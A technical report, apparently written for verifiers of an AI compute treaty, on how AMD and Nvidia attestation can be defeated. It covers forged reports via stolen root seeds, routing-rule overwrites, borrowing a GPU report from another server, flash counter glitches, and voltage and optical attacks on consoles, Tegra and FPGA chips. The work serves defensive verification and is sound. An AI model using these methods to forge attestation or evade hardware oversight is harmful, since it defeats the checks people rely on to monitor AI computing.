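AMD heard about BadFuse on April 8, 2026 and replied three weeks later that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket" because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This reasoning overlooks how the 2021 fix works. The fix allowed for attackers running code on old firmware but relied on them being unable to reach the root seed, and BadFuse shows that they can reach it.

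The later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors appear better protected because they also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin didn't test whether the seed fuses on these chips are write-protected. If they aren't, any other flaw that lets an attacker run code on the Secure Processor could have the same result.

### Forgeries that leave the seed alone

Other recent flaws on AMD servers break attestation without exposing the seed, and requiring a minimum version does help against these. One is EntrySign, a flaw in the microcode signature check that AMD disclosed in 2025. The processor should accept only microcode signed by AMD, but weak cryptography in the check meant that a host could load its own and undermine the protection of a confidential virtual machine from inside the processor. AMD released corrected microcode and firmware with higher version numbers.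 The microcode version enters at the last step of the key derivation, so a verifier can refuse every report from before the fix.

A verifier can rely on attestation reports to confirm a microcode update only if the processor's root seed is still secret. A host that has extracted the seed from a Milan server can keep the vulnerable microcode and sign its reports as if it had installed the update.

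*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another such flaw, which lets an attacker stop the Secure Processor's writes from reaching memory. The paper traces the loss to the Infinity Fabric inside the processor, which follows two sets of rules, one for requests to memory and one for requests to attached devices such as network cards. The Secure Processor sets the memory rules, and the main cores can't change them. The motherboard's startup firmware sets the device rules, because the board's maker knows which devices are attached.

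The fabric routes memory requests from the main cores using the memory rules, but for requests from the Secure Processor it checks the device rules first. A host can therefore write a device rule that covers the addresses of the Reverse Map Table, which records which virtual machine owns each page. The rule sends the Secure Processor's writes to a destination where no device responds, so the table still contains whatever the host put there.

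AMD doesn't treat the startup firmware as trusted, and Schlüter and colleagues could replace one of the firmware's modules with SEV-SNP still starting.

The researchers forged a report using the encrypted record that the Secure Processor keeps in main memory for each virtual machine. The record contains the launch measurement, and only the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. They started a virtual machine with the approved software and copied the encrypted measurement from its record. Then they started another with altered software and pasted the copy into that machine's record. The Secure Processor uses the same key for all these records until the server restarts, so the pasted data decrypted correctly, and the Secure Processor issued a validly signed report with the approved measurement.

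They also turned on debug mode for a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, by blindly overwriting the encrypted debug flag, as DDRop does on Intel TDX. Over 1,006 runs, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine can't detect the failed attempts.

Schlüter and colleagues tested only Zen 5, because they had no suitable motherboards for Zen 3 and Zen 4. They reported the attack to AMD in August 2025. According to them, the Secure Processor could stop the attack by checking that the routing rules are locked before it starts SEV-SNP, and then recomputing which addresses lead to memory. They couldn't tell whether the fabric checks device rules first because of a hardware bug or by design.

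Mior used another gap of this kind. The startup firmware has to configure much of the processor's internal network, and AMD has so far closed the gaps as researchers find them. Each fix comes with a new version number, which verifiers can require once the problem is known. Until then, the attestation report from a server under attack looks the same as any other.

### Counters in flash chips

AMD could have blocked MilanLaunchy if Milan rejected old bootloaders. To do that, a processor has to store the lowest version it may accept where the host can't lower that number.

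One possible defense against rollback is a replay-protected monotonic counter, a feature of some of the flash chips that hold a computer's firmware. The counter's value should only increase, and the processor verifies it with an authentication code based on a secret key it shares with the flash chip. PC makers use these counters to protect the state of the firmware TPM, a security module that runs as software inside the processor and, among other things, counts wrong PIN entries. That state is stored in encrypted form in the flash chip. Without a counter, a thief could save a copy, guess a few PINs, and restore the copy to reset the count, which is the same attack as replaying old data in memory.

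Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, published in November 2026 what they describe as the first public security analysis of these counters. They found several ways around them:

- Flash chips from Winbond, the largest maker, gave up the key for the current session when the researchers briefly disturbed their supply voltage. This took about a second, and an attacker with that key can report any counter value.
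- AMD's processors send the command to increase the counter but don't check that the counter went up. A small device between the processor and the flash chip can drop the command and answer that it succeeded.
- Two AMD desktops without such counters accepted an old copy of the flash contents straight away. The Intel machines without counters noticed the old copy, apparently because they have a counter of their own.

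An attacker needed at most 40 hours to find a four-digit Windows PIN, although the PC's lockout should have made the search take 69 days. The microcontroller in the attack device costs about $5. None of the manufacturers had committed to fixing the underlying flaws, but Microsoft said it would recommend longer PINs.

All of this concerns PCs, and Werling and colleagues found no product that uses the counters to block old firmware. Their results are still a reason not to use the counters this way on a server in a host state, because the host can glitch the flash chip or put a device in front of it. With the key, the researchers also increased a counter past its maximum of about 4.3 billion, which returned it to zero. This took four weeks on a Winbond chip and six on the others. If the counter held a minimum firmware version, every old version would then be valid again.

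Fuses inside the processor are a better place to store the minimum firmware version, because nobody can unburn them. But the firmware must be able to burn those fuses in the field, and BadFuse exploited that ability. A chip would need to let its firmware write to the version fuses while blocking all writes to the root seed.

### What a version requirement is worth

The standard advice after any flaw in a TEE is to require the latest firmware. On AMD servers, this works as long as the root seed is secret. A host that has the seed can sign attestation reports as the latest version while running any firmware, so raising the minimum version does not stop it.

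A verifier should therefore treat reports from Milan and older AMD servers as unproven claims. This includes past reports, at least those made since the 2021 voltage attack, because a forged report from 2022 looks the same as a real one. No published attack has extracted the root seed from Zen 4 or Zen 5. For those processors, the verifier should set a minimum version for each component and raise it soon after every fix.

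An inspector may be able to detect some seed thefts. If a host used the bit-by-bit method, all the seed fuses now hold a 1, and the chip can't derive the key that AMD certified. The host can hide this by running modified firmware that signs with the copied seed. If the inspector started the server from a clean copy of AMD's firmware and requested a report, its signature should fail to match the certificate. A chip with a replacement public key in its fuses should refuse to run AMD's firmware. But the voltage attack doesn't change the fuses, so a server that passes these checks may still have had its seed stolen.

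Once an attacker extracts a processor's seed, AMD can't issue a new one. AMD has no equivalent of Intel's process for replacing stolen attestation keys, because it derives its keys directly from the seed. The alternative signing key that AMD offers cloud companies doesn't help either, because the versioned key protects the channel that delivers it to the processor. The verifier therefore has to remove the processor from its inventory. A host moving 200 Milan servers to Zen 4 would have to replace the motherboards as well as the processors, because the two generations use different sockets.

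## Nvidia's confidential GPUs: what their attestation covers

Nvidia has offered GPU attestation since its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and continues it in Blackwell (the B200) and Rubin. A GPU's attestation report covers only its own firmware and settings, so software on the CPU side still has to measure the model weights and the program the GPU runs. A verifier that can't trust a server's CPU therefore can't rely on GPU attestation alone to check the training or inference that the agreement is about.

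Nvidia publishes little about the inner workings of its confidential GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They intercepted the messages between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 and compared them with Nvidia's patents.

### The processors behind the report

Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, an H100 has several smaller engines that handle security:

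- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware of the next one.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver.
- SEC2, a processor made for confidential computing, sets up the protected memory, wipes it after use and apparently produces the attestation report.
- The copy engines move data in and out of the GPU and encrypt or decrypt it on the way.

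The boot sequence is a chain in which each part checks the next. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller checks the FSP's firmware, and read-only code inside the GPU also checks it. Nvidia's driver, which runs in the confidential virtual machine, then tells the FSP where to find the GSP's first program. The FSP copies the program and verifies Nvidia's signature before letting it run. This program loads the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it, and starts it. SEC2 comes last, but Gu and colleagues couldn't see how it starts because the handover happens inside the chip.

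Gu and colleagues also found conflicting accounts of which processor produces the report. Nvidia staff said in a talk that the FSP does, but Nvidia's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But someone planning a voltage fault like the one on AMD's Secure Processor would need to know which processor to disturb and when.

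### A fused key and 64 hashes

Each GPU has an identity key in its fuses, which Nvidia calls the Device Identity Key. This key certifies the attestation key that signs reports. The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so GPUs with different firmware get different attestation keys.

Buhren and colleagues suggested something similar for AMD, but a key derived from altered firmware would be useless there because AMD would never have certified it. An Nvidia GPU certifies its own attestation keys, so a host that extracted the identity key could certify any attestation key on any computer. Nvidia couldn't replace the key in the fuses, but it could revoke the GPU's certificate, and its standard verification software asks an Nvidia server about revocations each time.

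The attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, plus a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verification software downloads a signed list of acceptable hashes from Nvidia and compares it with the hashes in the report. The firmware is closed-source, so neither state can work out the acceptable hashes for itself, and both have to accept Nvidia's list.

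None of the records covers model weights, and the report usually could not include them because they are loaded after the GPU signs it, as ordinary data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a startup in which the driver sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, then attests it, and only then lets programs run.

The attestation report can't show whether a GPU is running inference or training. A GPU with the same firmware and settings should produce the same measurements in both cases. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of both on an Intel server with eight B200s. Confidential mode slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent and the training of two models of just over 40 billion parameters by 10 to 13 percent. A host that wanted to train in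 secret could leave confidential mode on and accept the slowdown.

Nvidia's driver does not run programs until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the attestation software normally sets the bit, but users can also set it by hand. The safeguard therefore depends on the software in the virtual machine being trustworthy.

### The encrypted channel

The GSP and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out from their exchange. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from this secret. The copy engines use 32 of them, with separate keys for each direction, and the GSP and SEC2 use six each.

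The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and puts it in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU then fetches the data over PCIe and decrypts it. Nvidia uses AES-GCM, which combines encryption with an authentication tag and a counter that goes up with every message.

Suppose the virtual machine sends the same block of weights twice, as messages 41 and 42. The ciphertexts differ because the counters differ, so a host can't build a dictionary as TEE.fail did for memory traffic. If the host records message 41 and resends it when the GPU's counter has reached 60, the GPU decrypts it using 60, finds that the tag doesn't match, and rejects the message. A PCIe interposer therefore gains much less than an interposer on the memory bus. Counters add little overhead here, as on the link between two Intel processors.

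Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but not the surrounding metadata. A host can see when commands pass and can alter the pointers to the next one, which may let it reorder, repeat or skip commands. It can also infer something about the size of a transfer from its timing, because transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

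Gu and colleagues also tried to read all the GPU's control registers from the host. With confidential mode off, about 8 percent returned a value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia doesn't document what most of those registers do.

Gu and colleagues didn't turn any of these leaks into control of the GPU, but they couldn't fully examine the path that matters most here, the one that carries weights and programs, because Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software handles it. They saw the software fetch encryption keys and had to speculate about the rest.

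### Memory, PCIe and NVLink

A GPU exchanges data with its own memory, with the CPU over PCIe, and with other GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. The protection differs by generation:

| Link | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Closed to the host and other GPUs, probably not encrypted | Closed to the host, encryption unsettled | Nvidia promises protection without saying how |
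| PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted | Nvidia includes "interconnects" without details |
| NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Part of the protected area |

Published accounts disagree on whether Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts HBM, the stacked memory mounted in the same package as the GPU die. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud clusters, says the mode extends memory encryption to the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid also write that weights stay encrypted there, but they did not audit any security property, and their list of places where encryption adds time omits GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the H100's HBM is unprotected and that the Blackwell B100 adds HBM encryption. No cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time, so there was none to test.

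Nvidia's documents suggest that HBM on Hopper is unencrypted. In ACM Queue, its engineers describe a form of access control in which the GPU sets aside a protected region of memory and blocks the CPU and other GPUs from reaching it, so that the GPU can work in HBM at full speed. Gu and colleagues likewise write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory to be processed.

Nvidia's documents don't make clear whether the B200 encrypts its HBM. The release notes of August 2025 mention encrypted traffic between the GPU and its "external video memory" only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. The entries for Hopper and the B200 have no such line. This suggests that Nvidia encrypts memory that an attacker can reach on the circuit board and relies on the package to protect HBM. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention in passing the keys used to encrypt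 "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could refer to HBM or to data on its way to the GPU.

Even without encryption, HBM is much harder to tap than a server's main memory. It has no slot for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package. Gu and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope because they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a host state could tolerate losing some chips. It would also gain more from changing this memory than from reading it, since it already knows what it put there. The GSP's main firmware stays in the GPU's memory after it is checked at startup, as do the agreed weights after the virtual machine has hashed them. If a host could change either one later, the attestation report would stay the same. Nobody has publicly shown such a change on a data-center GPU.

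On PCIe, Hopper and Blackwell both still used bounce buffers in early 2026. A newer method encrypts the PCIe link and lets the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly. It needs support from both the GPU and the CPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the Linux kernel received its first support for this method in February 2026.

Nvidia introduced NVLink encryption with Blackwell. When eight Hopper GPUs work together for one virtual machine, the traffic between them is unencrypted, for speed. Someone who could tap NVLink or control the switches between the GPUs could read or change that traffic. Blackwell has dedicated encryption hardware. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, promised that performance wouldn't degrade, but Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 percent performance loss in training and attribute all of it to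 encrypted traffic between GPUs.

Rubin has little documentation. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page, describes a single security domain covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs and the links between them. If Vera takes over attesting the virtual machine, Intel's stolen keys will no longer matter on these systems. Verifiers would then depend on Vera's attestation, which outsiders have had little chance to test.

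### Borrowing a report from another computer

TEE.fail, which extracted an Intel certification key from memory traffic, also defeated Nvidia's attestation without attacking a GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on the attack, reports that this was possible because Nvidia's attestation report isn't tied to the particular virtual machine that the GPU is serving. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's quote with the stolen key, obtained a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own. They ran a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for language models, both without any protection.

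A fresh challenge doesn't stop a host from passing off a GPU in one server as a GPU in another. Suppose the verifier sends a random number to server A, which is running a secret training run. The host forwards the number to server B in another building, where a GPU in confidential mode signs a new report that includes it. The host then sends that report with a forged quote for server A. The signatures are valid and the number is right. The certificate identifies the GPU, so a verifier that knows which GPU belongs in which server would notice the swap, but one that accepts any genuine Nvidia GPU would not.

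The GPU's report could instead include a value tied to a single virtual machine, such as a hash of the encrypted session between that machine and the GPU, and the CPU's quote would have to include the same value. A report from the GPU in server B would then contain the hash of a session with server B's virtual machine and wouldn't match the quote for server A. The GPU would have to take the hash from its own session, because otherwise the host could ask server B's GPU to sign the hash for server A.

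It is unclear whether Nvidia has added such a field since TEE.fail. Nvidia's documents from August 2025, two months before the attack became public, don't describe one. Other companies have since combined the two kinds of evidence at the verifier's end. Intel's Trust Authority, an online verification service, can check a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs together, according to Intel (2026). A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, defines a combined result for TDX virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The aim is for the components to be "cryptographically bound". Checking the two reports together doesn't mean that the GPU has signed anything about the virtual machine.

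Even a proper binding would achieve little against a host state with a stolen Intel key. The host could open a session with the GPU from its own unprotected software and forge a quote with the matching hash. The binding would stop someone without access to a genuine GPU, such as a fraudulent cloud company selling access to protected GPUs it doesn't own, but the host state in the treaty example has genuine GPUs in all 200 diverted servers.

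The newer PCIe method has the same limit. CPU-side firmware checks the GPU and admits it to the virtual machine, so an attacker who forges a quote can claim that the check took place. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with a Xeon 6 processor, whose family is on Intel's list of platforms affected by TEE.fail.

### Attacks on the GPU itself

Most published attacks on Nvidia GPUs help one program spy on or interfere with another on the same GPU. Gu and colleagues list leaks through shared caches, gaps in the partitions that divide a GPU among several users, and code injection. These attacks matter to cloud customers who share hardware, but a host state gains little from them because it can already run any program it likes on its own GPUs.

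Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading one row of cells until some cells in neighboring rows change value. GPUHammer, published by University of Toronto researchers in 2025, did this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. It produced only eight bit flips, but one flip in the right weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 percent to under 1 percent. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which fixes single flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed and usable memory. In 2026, GPUBreach flipped bits in the page tables of GDDR6 cards, which gave the attacker's program access to memory belonging to others.

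The Toronto team saw no bit flips on an A100, a data-center GPU with HBM, and newer HBM has error correction built into the memory chips. A few flipped bits in the weights also wouldn't turn an inference server into a training server. The GSP's firmware would be a more worrying target, because it stays in the GPU's memory after the startup check. An attacker would need to cause flips at a chosen location in HBM that error correction doesn't repair, and nobody has reported doing that.

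Electromagnetic leakage is a side channel that an attacker can use without running anything on the GPU. A chip's power draw and the weak radio signals it gives off both change with its work. *Graphics Peeping Unit*, a 2022 paper, used these signals from ordinary graphics cards to work out which websites someone was visiting and when they pressed a key. BarraCUDA, a 2023 attack, recovered a neural network's weights from the emissions of one of Nvidia's small Jetson computers, using a probe placed close to the chip.

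A host state might use a probe near the die to recover the GPU's identity key while the GPU signs with it. Attackers have taken keys from many smaller chips this way. On a data-center GPU, the security processors' signals would be mixed with those of a chip drawing hundreds of watts, unless the attacker had it sign reports while the rest of the GPU was idle. No one has published an attempt on Hopper or Blackwell, and it is also unknown whether Nvidia built in any defense.

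There is also no public case of anyone extracting a Device Identity Key from a data-center GPU or getting its security processors to run altered firmware. This is weak evidence that the GPUs are secure. Gu and colleagues examined the H100 mostly through software and from outside the chip, so their results don't show whether it would resist voltage faults or probes. Each GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars, which discourages university researchers from experiments that may destroy it. Researchers also had the easier option of stealing the CPU's key, which made attacking the GPU unnecessary. Hackers did use faults against the startup code of Nvidia's Tegra chips, which were cheap and sold in the millions.

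Nvidia hasn't defined which physical attacks count as basic, which it covers, and which count as sophisticated, which it doesn't. A voltage fault using $42 of equipment could count as either. A state laboratory might also have a working attack on the identity key that it hasn't disclosed. The damage would depend on whether one method worked on every GPU and how long it took per GPU. If each of the 200 diverted servers holds eight GPUs, and the verifier tracks each GPU individually, the host would have to extract 1,600 keys.

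### Telling GPUs apart by their timing

Since May 2026, several groups have tried to identify GPUs without using Nvidia's keys. A GPU die contains many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of cores that do the computing, and their distances to each part of the memory system differ slightly. A small program can time memory reads from every SM and record the delays as a map.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, kept an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and found that the delays typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. Their program always told this card apart from an RTX PRO 6000, but that proves little because the two products have different numbers of SMs. They acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the program can tell apart two GPUs of the same model. The method does detect larger differences between GPU generations.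 The SMs of an H200 and a B200 each split into two groups in a characteristic way, while those of an older V100 did not.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) tested the harder case of telling apart two cards of the same model. The two L40s had nearly the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. But their latency maps differed by 12.4 cycles per streaming multiprocessor (SM) (standard deviation), about two thousand times the measurement noise, and a classifier told the cards apart every time. Part of the difference arises because the manufacturer disables two of the 144 SMs on each die, and not always the same two.

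*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) measured 24 rented H200s, with 480 runs of about three seconds each. Runs on the same GPU mostly resembled each other much more than runs on different GPUs, though a GPU occasionally gave a result far from its usual one. An inventory of tens of thousands of GPUs would contain many more pairs of GPUs with similar results than a set of 24.

A verifier that recorded every declared GPU's map at the start could notice when a different GPU answers. This would expose the borrowed report, because the GPU in server B has its own map. Alpay and Alpay also use network delays to estimate a GPU's location, and in one test they placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center.

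But the map isn't secret, so a host can measure its own GPUs, store the results and have ordinary software return them with a little noise added. Alpay and Alpay concede that a host with physical control can also refuse to run the program, and they describe the method as suited to cooperative hosts. A program that asked for a different pattern of reads each time would be harder to fake, but the verifier would need a way to predict the right answer for a GPU it can't physically access. Confidential mode could also be an obstacle, because Nvidia disables performance counters there, and Asad and Grunseid found fine-grained timing on the GPU restricted, to stop programs from learning things through timing. The fingerprinting tests ran without confidential mode, so it's an open question whether a verifier could use fingerprinting and confidential mode on the same GPU.

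## Consoles, Tegra chips and FPGAs: hardware attacked by its owner

Game consoles have a longer public record of physical attacks than data-center GPUs because they are cheap and many owners want to bypass their security to run copied games or their own programs. An owner can open a console, spend years working on it and ruin several. A state that hosts AI servers can do the same with them, and has more money. Attackers have also targeted Nvidia's Tegra chips, which combine a CPU and a GPU for consoles, cars and small computers, and FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase.

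### The PlayStation Vita

The security processor in Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld console released in 2012, starts from a boot ROM, which is code permanently fixed in the chip at the factory. The boot ROM hides itself early in startup so that later software can't read it. Lu (2019), in *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, extracted it by briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage.

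Lu also explains why a voltage drop causes mistakes. A signal inside a processor passes through a chain of logic gates, and the next part of the circuit stores the result when the clock ticks. Gates slow down or stop when the voltage falls. For a chain of N gates, the delay is roughly

delay ≥ D + N × g

where D is the length of the voltage drop and g is the average time a gate needs. Suppose a chain has 200 gates that need 0.1 nanoseconds each, and the clock allows 27 nanoseconds. The signal normally arrives after 20 nanoseconds, with time to spare. If the voltage drops for 10 nanoseconds, it arrives after at least 30, and the processor may store a wrong value. Long chains, such as those that do arithmetic, are the most exposed.

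The Vita's boot ROM reads the next program's size from storage before loading the program, and restarts the console if the size is too large. Lu wrote an excessive size into storage and lowered the voltage during the check. When the fault worked, the boot ROM copied too much data, and Lu's code overwrote the code the processor was running.

Lu used an open-source fault kit and ran a script overnight to find the right timing. After that, the fault worked more than 80 percent of the time, as long as nobody touched the equipment. The boot ROM erases parts of itself as it runs, so Lu had to repeat the fault at earlier and earlier points to recover the erased parts.

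Sony's designers had expected such attacks. After a failed check, the boot ROM waits a random time before restarting, which makes it hard to tell from the timing which check failed. But Lu only had to watch the storage traffic to spot a success, because the console requests the first block of the next program only then. Apparently nothing in the chip reacted to the voltage drop, and a single fault was enough to get past the size check.

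### Two generations of Tegra

Nintendo's Switch console, released in 2017, uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. The chip's boot ROM makes itself unreadable just before it starts the next program. Several researchers used a voltage drop to skip the instruction that sets this lock, and others skipped the signature check on later programs.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the next generation, the Tegra X2, was any better. Introduced in January 2016, the chip went into driver-assistance computers in Tesla cars and entertainment systems in Mercedes cars. Its boot ROM contains a hidden program, used by Nvidia for factory testing, that accepts code over a serial connection and runs it with the highest privileges. The program verifies a checksum but no signature, because only the chip's fuses are supposed to stop anyone from reaching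 it. The boot ROM reads these fuses at every start to determine whether the chip is a test unit, and in shipped products they are set to indicate that it is not.

The researchers lowered the voltage while the boot ROM was acting on this answer. They first succeeded after about eight hours of automated attempts. Once they knew the right moment, they could succeed in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. They extracted the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt Nvidia's next boot stage.

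They list the defenses that would have made this harder:

- Circuits can watch the supply voltage and raise an alarm when it drops.
- The code can check an important condition twice.
- It can store "yes" and "no" as values that differ in many bits, so that a small error can't turn one into the other.
- A counter can track whether the program has gone through its steps in the right order.

Nvidia already knew about most of the software defenses. Leaked source code for a revised version of the X1 shows them in use, but the X2 lacks them. The leaked code also helped the researchers understand the X2.

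Nvidia confirmed the results and said all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. It suggested that makers of devices with the X2 cover the exposed parts of the circuit board with epoxy and metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues point out that someone who wants to break only one device could move the chip to their own board. A host state could do the same with a GPU, so protections on the board would probably not delay it for long.

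The X2 results don't show that an H100 is vulnerable, because the H100's startup processors have a different design and Nvidia may have hardened them. A verifier would still want evidence, such as independent fault tests, before relying on those processors.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has also tried to stop customers from using its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2021 it announced that its RTX 3060 gaming card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It said the limit relied on a secure exchange between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. A month later, Nvidia mistakenly released a developer driver that removed the limit on some cards. Mining programs gradually recovered part of the lost speed on other models, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said recovered all of it.

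Nvidia's limiter is the closest commercial precedent for a GPU that permits inference and slows down training. It had to distinguish a permitted workload from a forbidden one that the owner was free to rewrite, and it held for 15 months at most. The stakes were modest, and a treaty could justify a much more careful design. But Nvidia's own mistake would have been just as damaging under a treaty, because a limiter that accepts the manufacturer's signature also accepts software that the manufacturer signs in error.

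### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One resisted hacking longest. It went on sale in November 2013, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), the Microsoft engineer Chen said that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that nobody had yet done so with the Xbox One. He said the designers trusted no data that the chip read from flash storage, the hard disk or even main memory. Intel and AMD follow a less strict rule on their current servers, where old data from memory can pass as new.

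The Xbox One's security processor, part of a chip that Microsoft designed with AMD, has a boot ROM with only about 19 kilobytes of code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists the ROM's protections, including two signatures on the next program, error correction on the instructions it reads, disabled debugging connections and random delays that disrupt an attacker's timing. A separate hardware unit restricts which memory the code may use. Microsoft designed the code to withstand several well-aimed faults, according to the abstract of *Hacking the Xbox One*, the 2026 RE//verse talk that announced the break.

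The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke it in 2026 with two voltage drops during a single startup. The first skips the code that switches on the memory restrictions. The second disturbs the processor while it copies data that the attacker has placed in flash storage, which makes it jump into that data and run it. Each fault succeeds about once in 100 attempts, so both succeed about once in 10,000. The voltage attack on AMD's server processors needed only several hundred attempts on average.

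An attacker who induces both faults controls the security processor before it has derived any keys or checked any signatures, and can decrypt all of the console's firmware. Microsoft can't repair the code because it is fixed in the silicon, but the attack works only on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026).

Finding reliable settings took millions of restarts. If each restart took five seconds, a million would take 58 days on one console but little more than a day in a laboratory with 50. The settings would probably vary somewhat between consoles, as they did between AMD's processors, so the laboratory would find a common starting point and then tune the settings further for each new console.

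Microsoft's boot ROM went twelve years without a published break. Most data centers replace their GPUs sooner than that, so an equally careful boot ROM might protect a GPU for as long as it is in use. But a state laboratory that broke Microsoft's earlier would have kept the break secret.

### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 is a small, inexpensive Raspberry Pi microcontroller with built-in defenses against faults. In August 2024, soon after launching it, the company offered $10,000, later $20,000, to anyone who could read a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. According to Keysight, a signature check at startup and a read lock protected the 128-bit secret.

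The contest closed on December 31, 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* reports that four winners each received the full prize and that all valid entries needed physical access. *Security through Transparency*, a paper on the results, describes five attacks that use voltage drops, electromagnetic pulses or laser light. The attacks re-enabled debugging connections that the maker had disabled, started unsigned firmware and bypassed signature checks. According to Keysight, the laser equipment was home-built and cost less than 1,000 euros.

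Raspberry Pi had more success with a second contest, opened in July 2025, which challenged entrants to extract the chip's encryption key by measuring its power consumption. To defend against this, the chip splits sensitive values into random pieces and randomizes the order in which it reads memory. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so Raspberry Pi removed the random ordering to make the task easier.

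| Chip | On sale | Startup protection publicly broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1, in the Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2017 | Under a year |
| PlayStation Vita | 2012 | 2019 | About 7 years |
| Tegra X2 | 2016 | 2021 | About 5 years |
| Xbox One, original model | 2013 | 2026 | About 12 years |
| RP2350 | 2024 | 2024 | Under 5 months |

These times depend on how many skilled people tried and when they started. The prize may largely explain why the RP2350 was broken so quickly, even though its defenses were better than the X2's.

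### Reading a chip through its back

Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips, including data-center GPUs, face down. The transistors and wires are on the underside, and the side facing up is plain silicon, which lets near-infrared light through. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that an attacker can take off the lid, grind down the silicon and look straight at the transistors. They can also fire a laser through the silicon to cause faults. Many secure chips have a mesh of wires that detects drilling, but it usually covers the front rather than the exposed back.

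In optical probing, the attacker scans a laser across the back of the chip. The amount of reflected light depends slightly on whether a transistor is on or off, so the reflections reveal the data passing through it. If the attacker varies the supply voltage in a regular pattern, the same effect produces an image of every stored bit in the field of view. The chip must be powered during the attack, and the method doesn't destroy it.

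Researchers developed these techniques largely on FPGAs. Each time an FPGA is switched on, it loads a file called a bitstream that defines its circuits. Companies encrypt the bitstream so that rivals can't copy the design, and the chip decrypts it with a stored key. The decrypted data must therefore appear somewhere on the chip, where an attacker can look for it. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues recorded this data on a commercial FPGA without needing the key. According to teaching slides from TU Graz (2021), the chip was from the 7-series, now an AMD product line, and recording the data took 43 minutes, while the whole attack took about ten days.

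Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) announced Starbleed, a flaw in the bitstream encryption of 7-series FPGAs that gave attackers complete control and that only replacing the chips could fix. Two optical attacks followed in 2026. *Leakback CRC* (Seifert, Paar and colleagues, 2026) exploits a safety feature in which the FPGA repeatedly rereads its own configuration to check for bits flipped by radiation. The researchers recorded the unencrypted configuration as it was reread and reconstructed the entire circuit, though not the data it was working on. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*, published in February 2026, credits a different group of researchers for the same kind of attack, so two teams may have found it independently.

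The second attack defeats a workaround used by some designers who distrust AMD's built-in encryption and decrypt parts of the bitstream in circuits of their own. According to AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026), a researcher recovered the decrypted data as it left those circuits for the chip's configuration memory. AMD said such access was "outside the threat model" for these chips and advised customers at higher risk to use tamper-responsive enclosures or embed the electronics in resin. It has since announced FPGA-based chips with a protective layer on the back.

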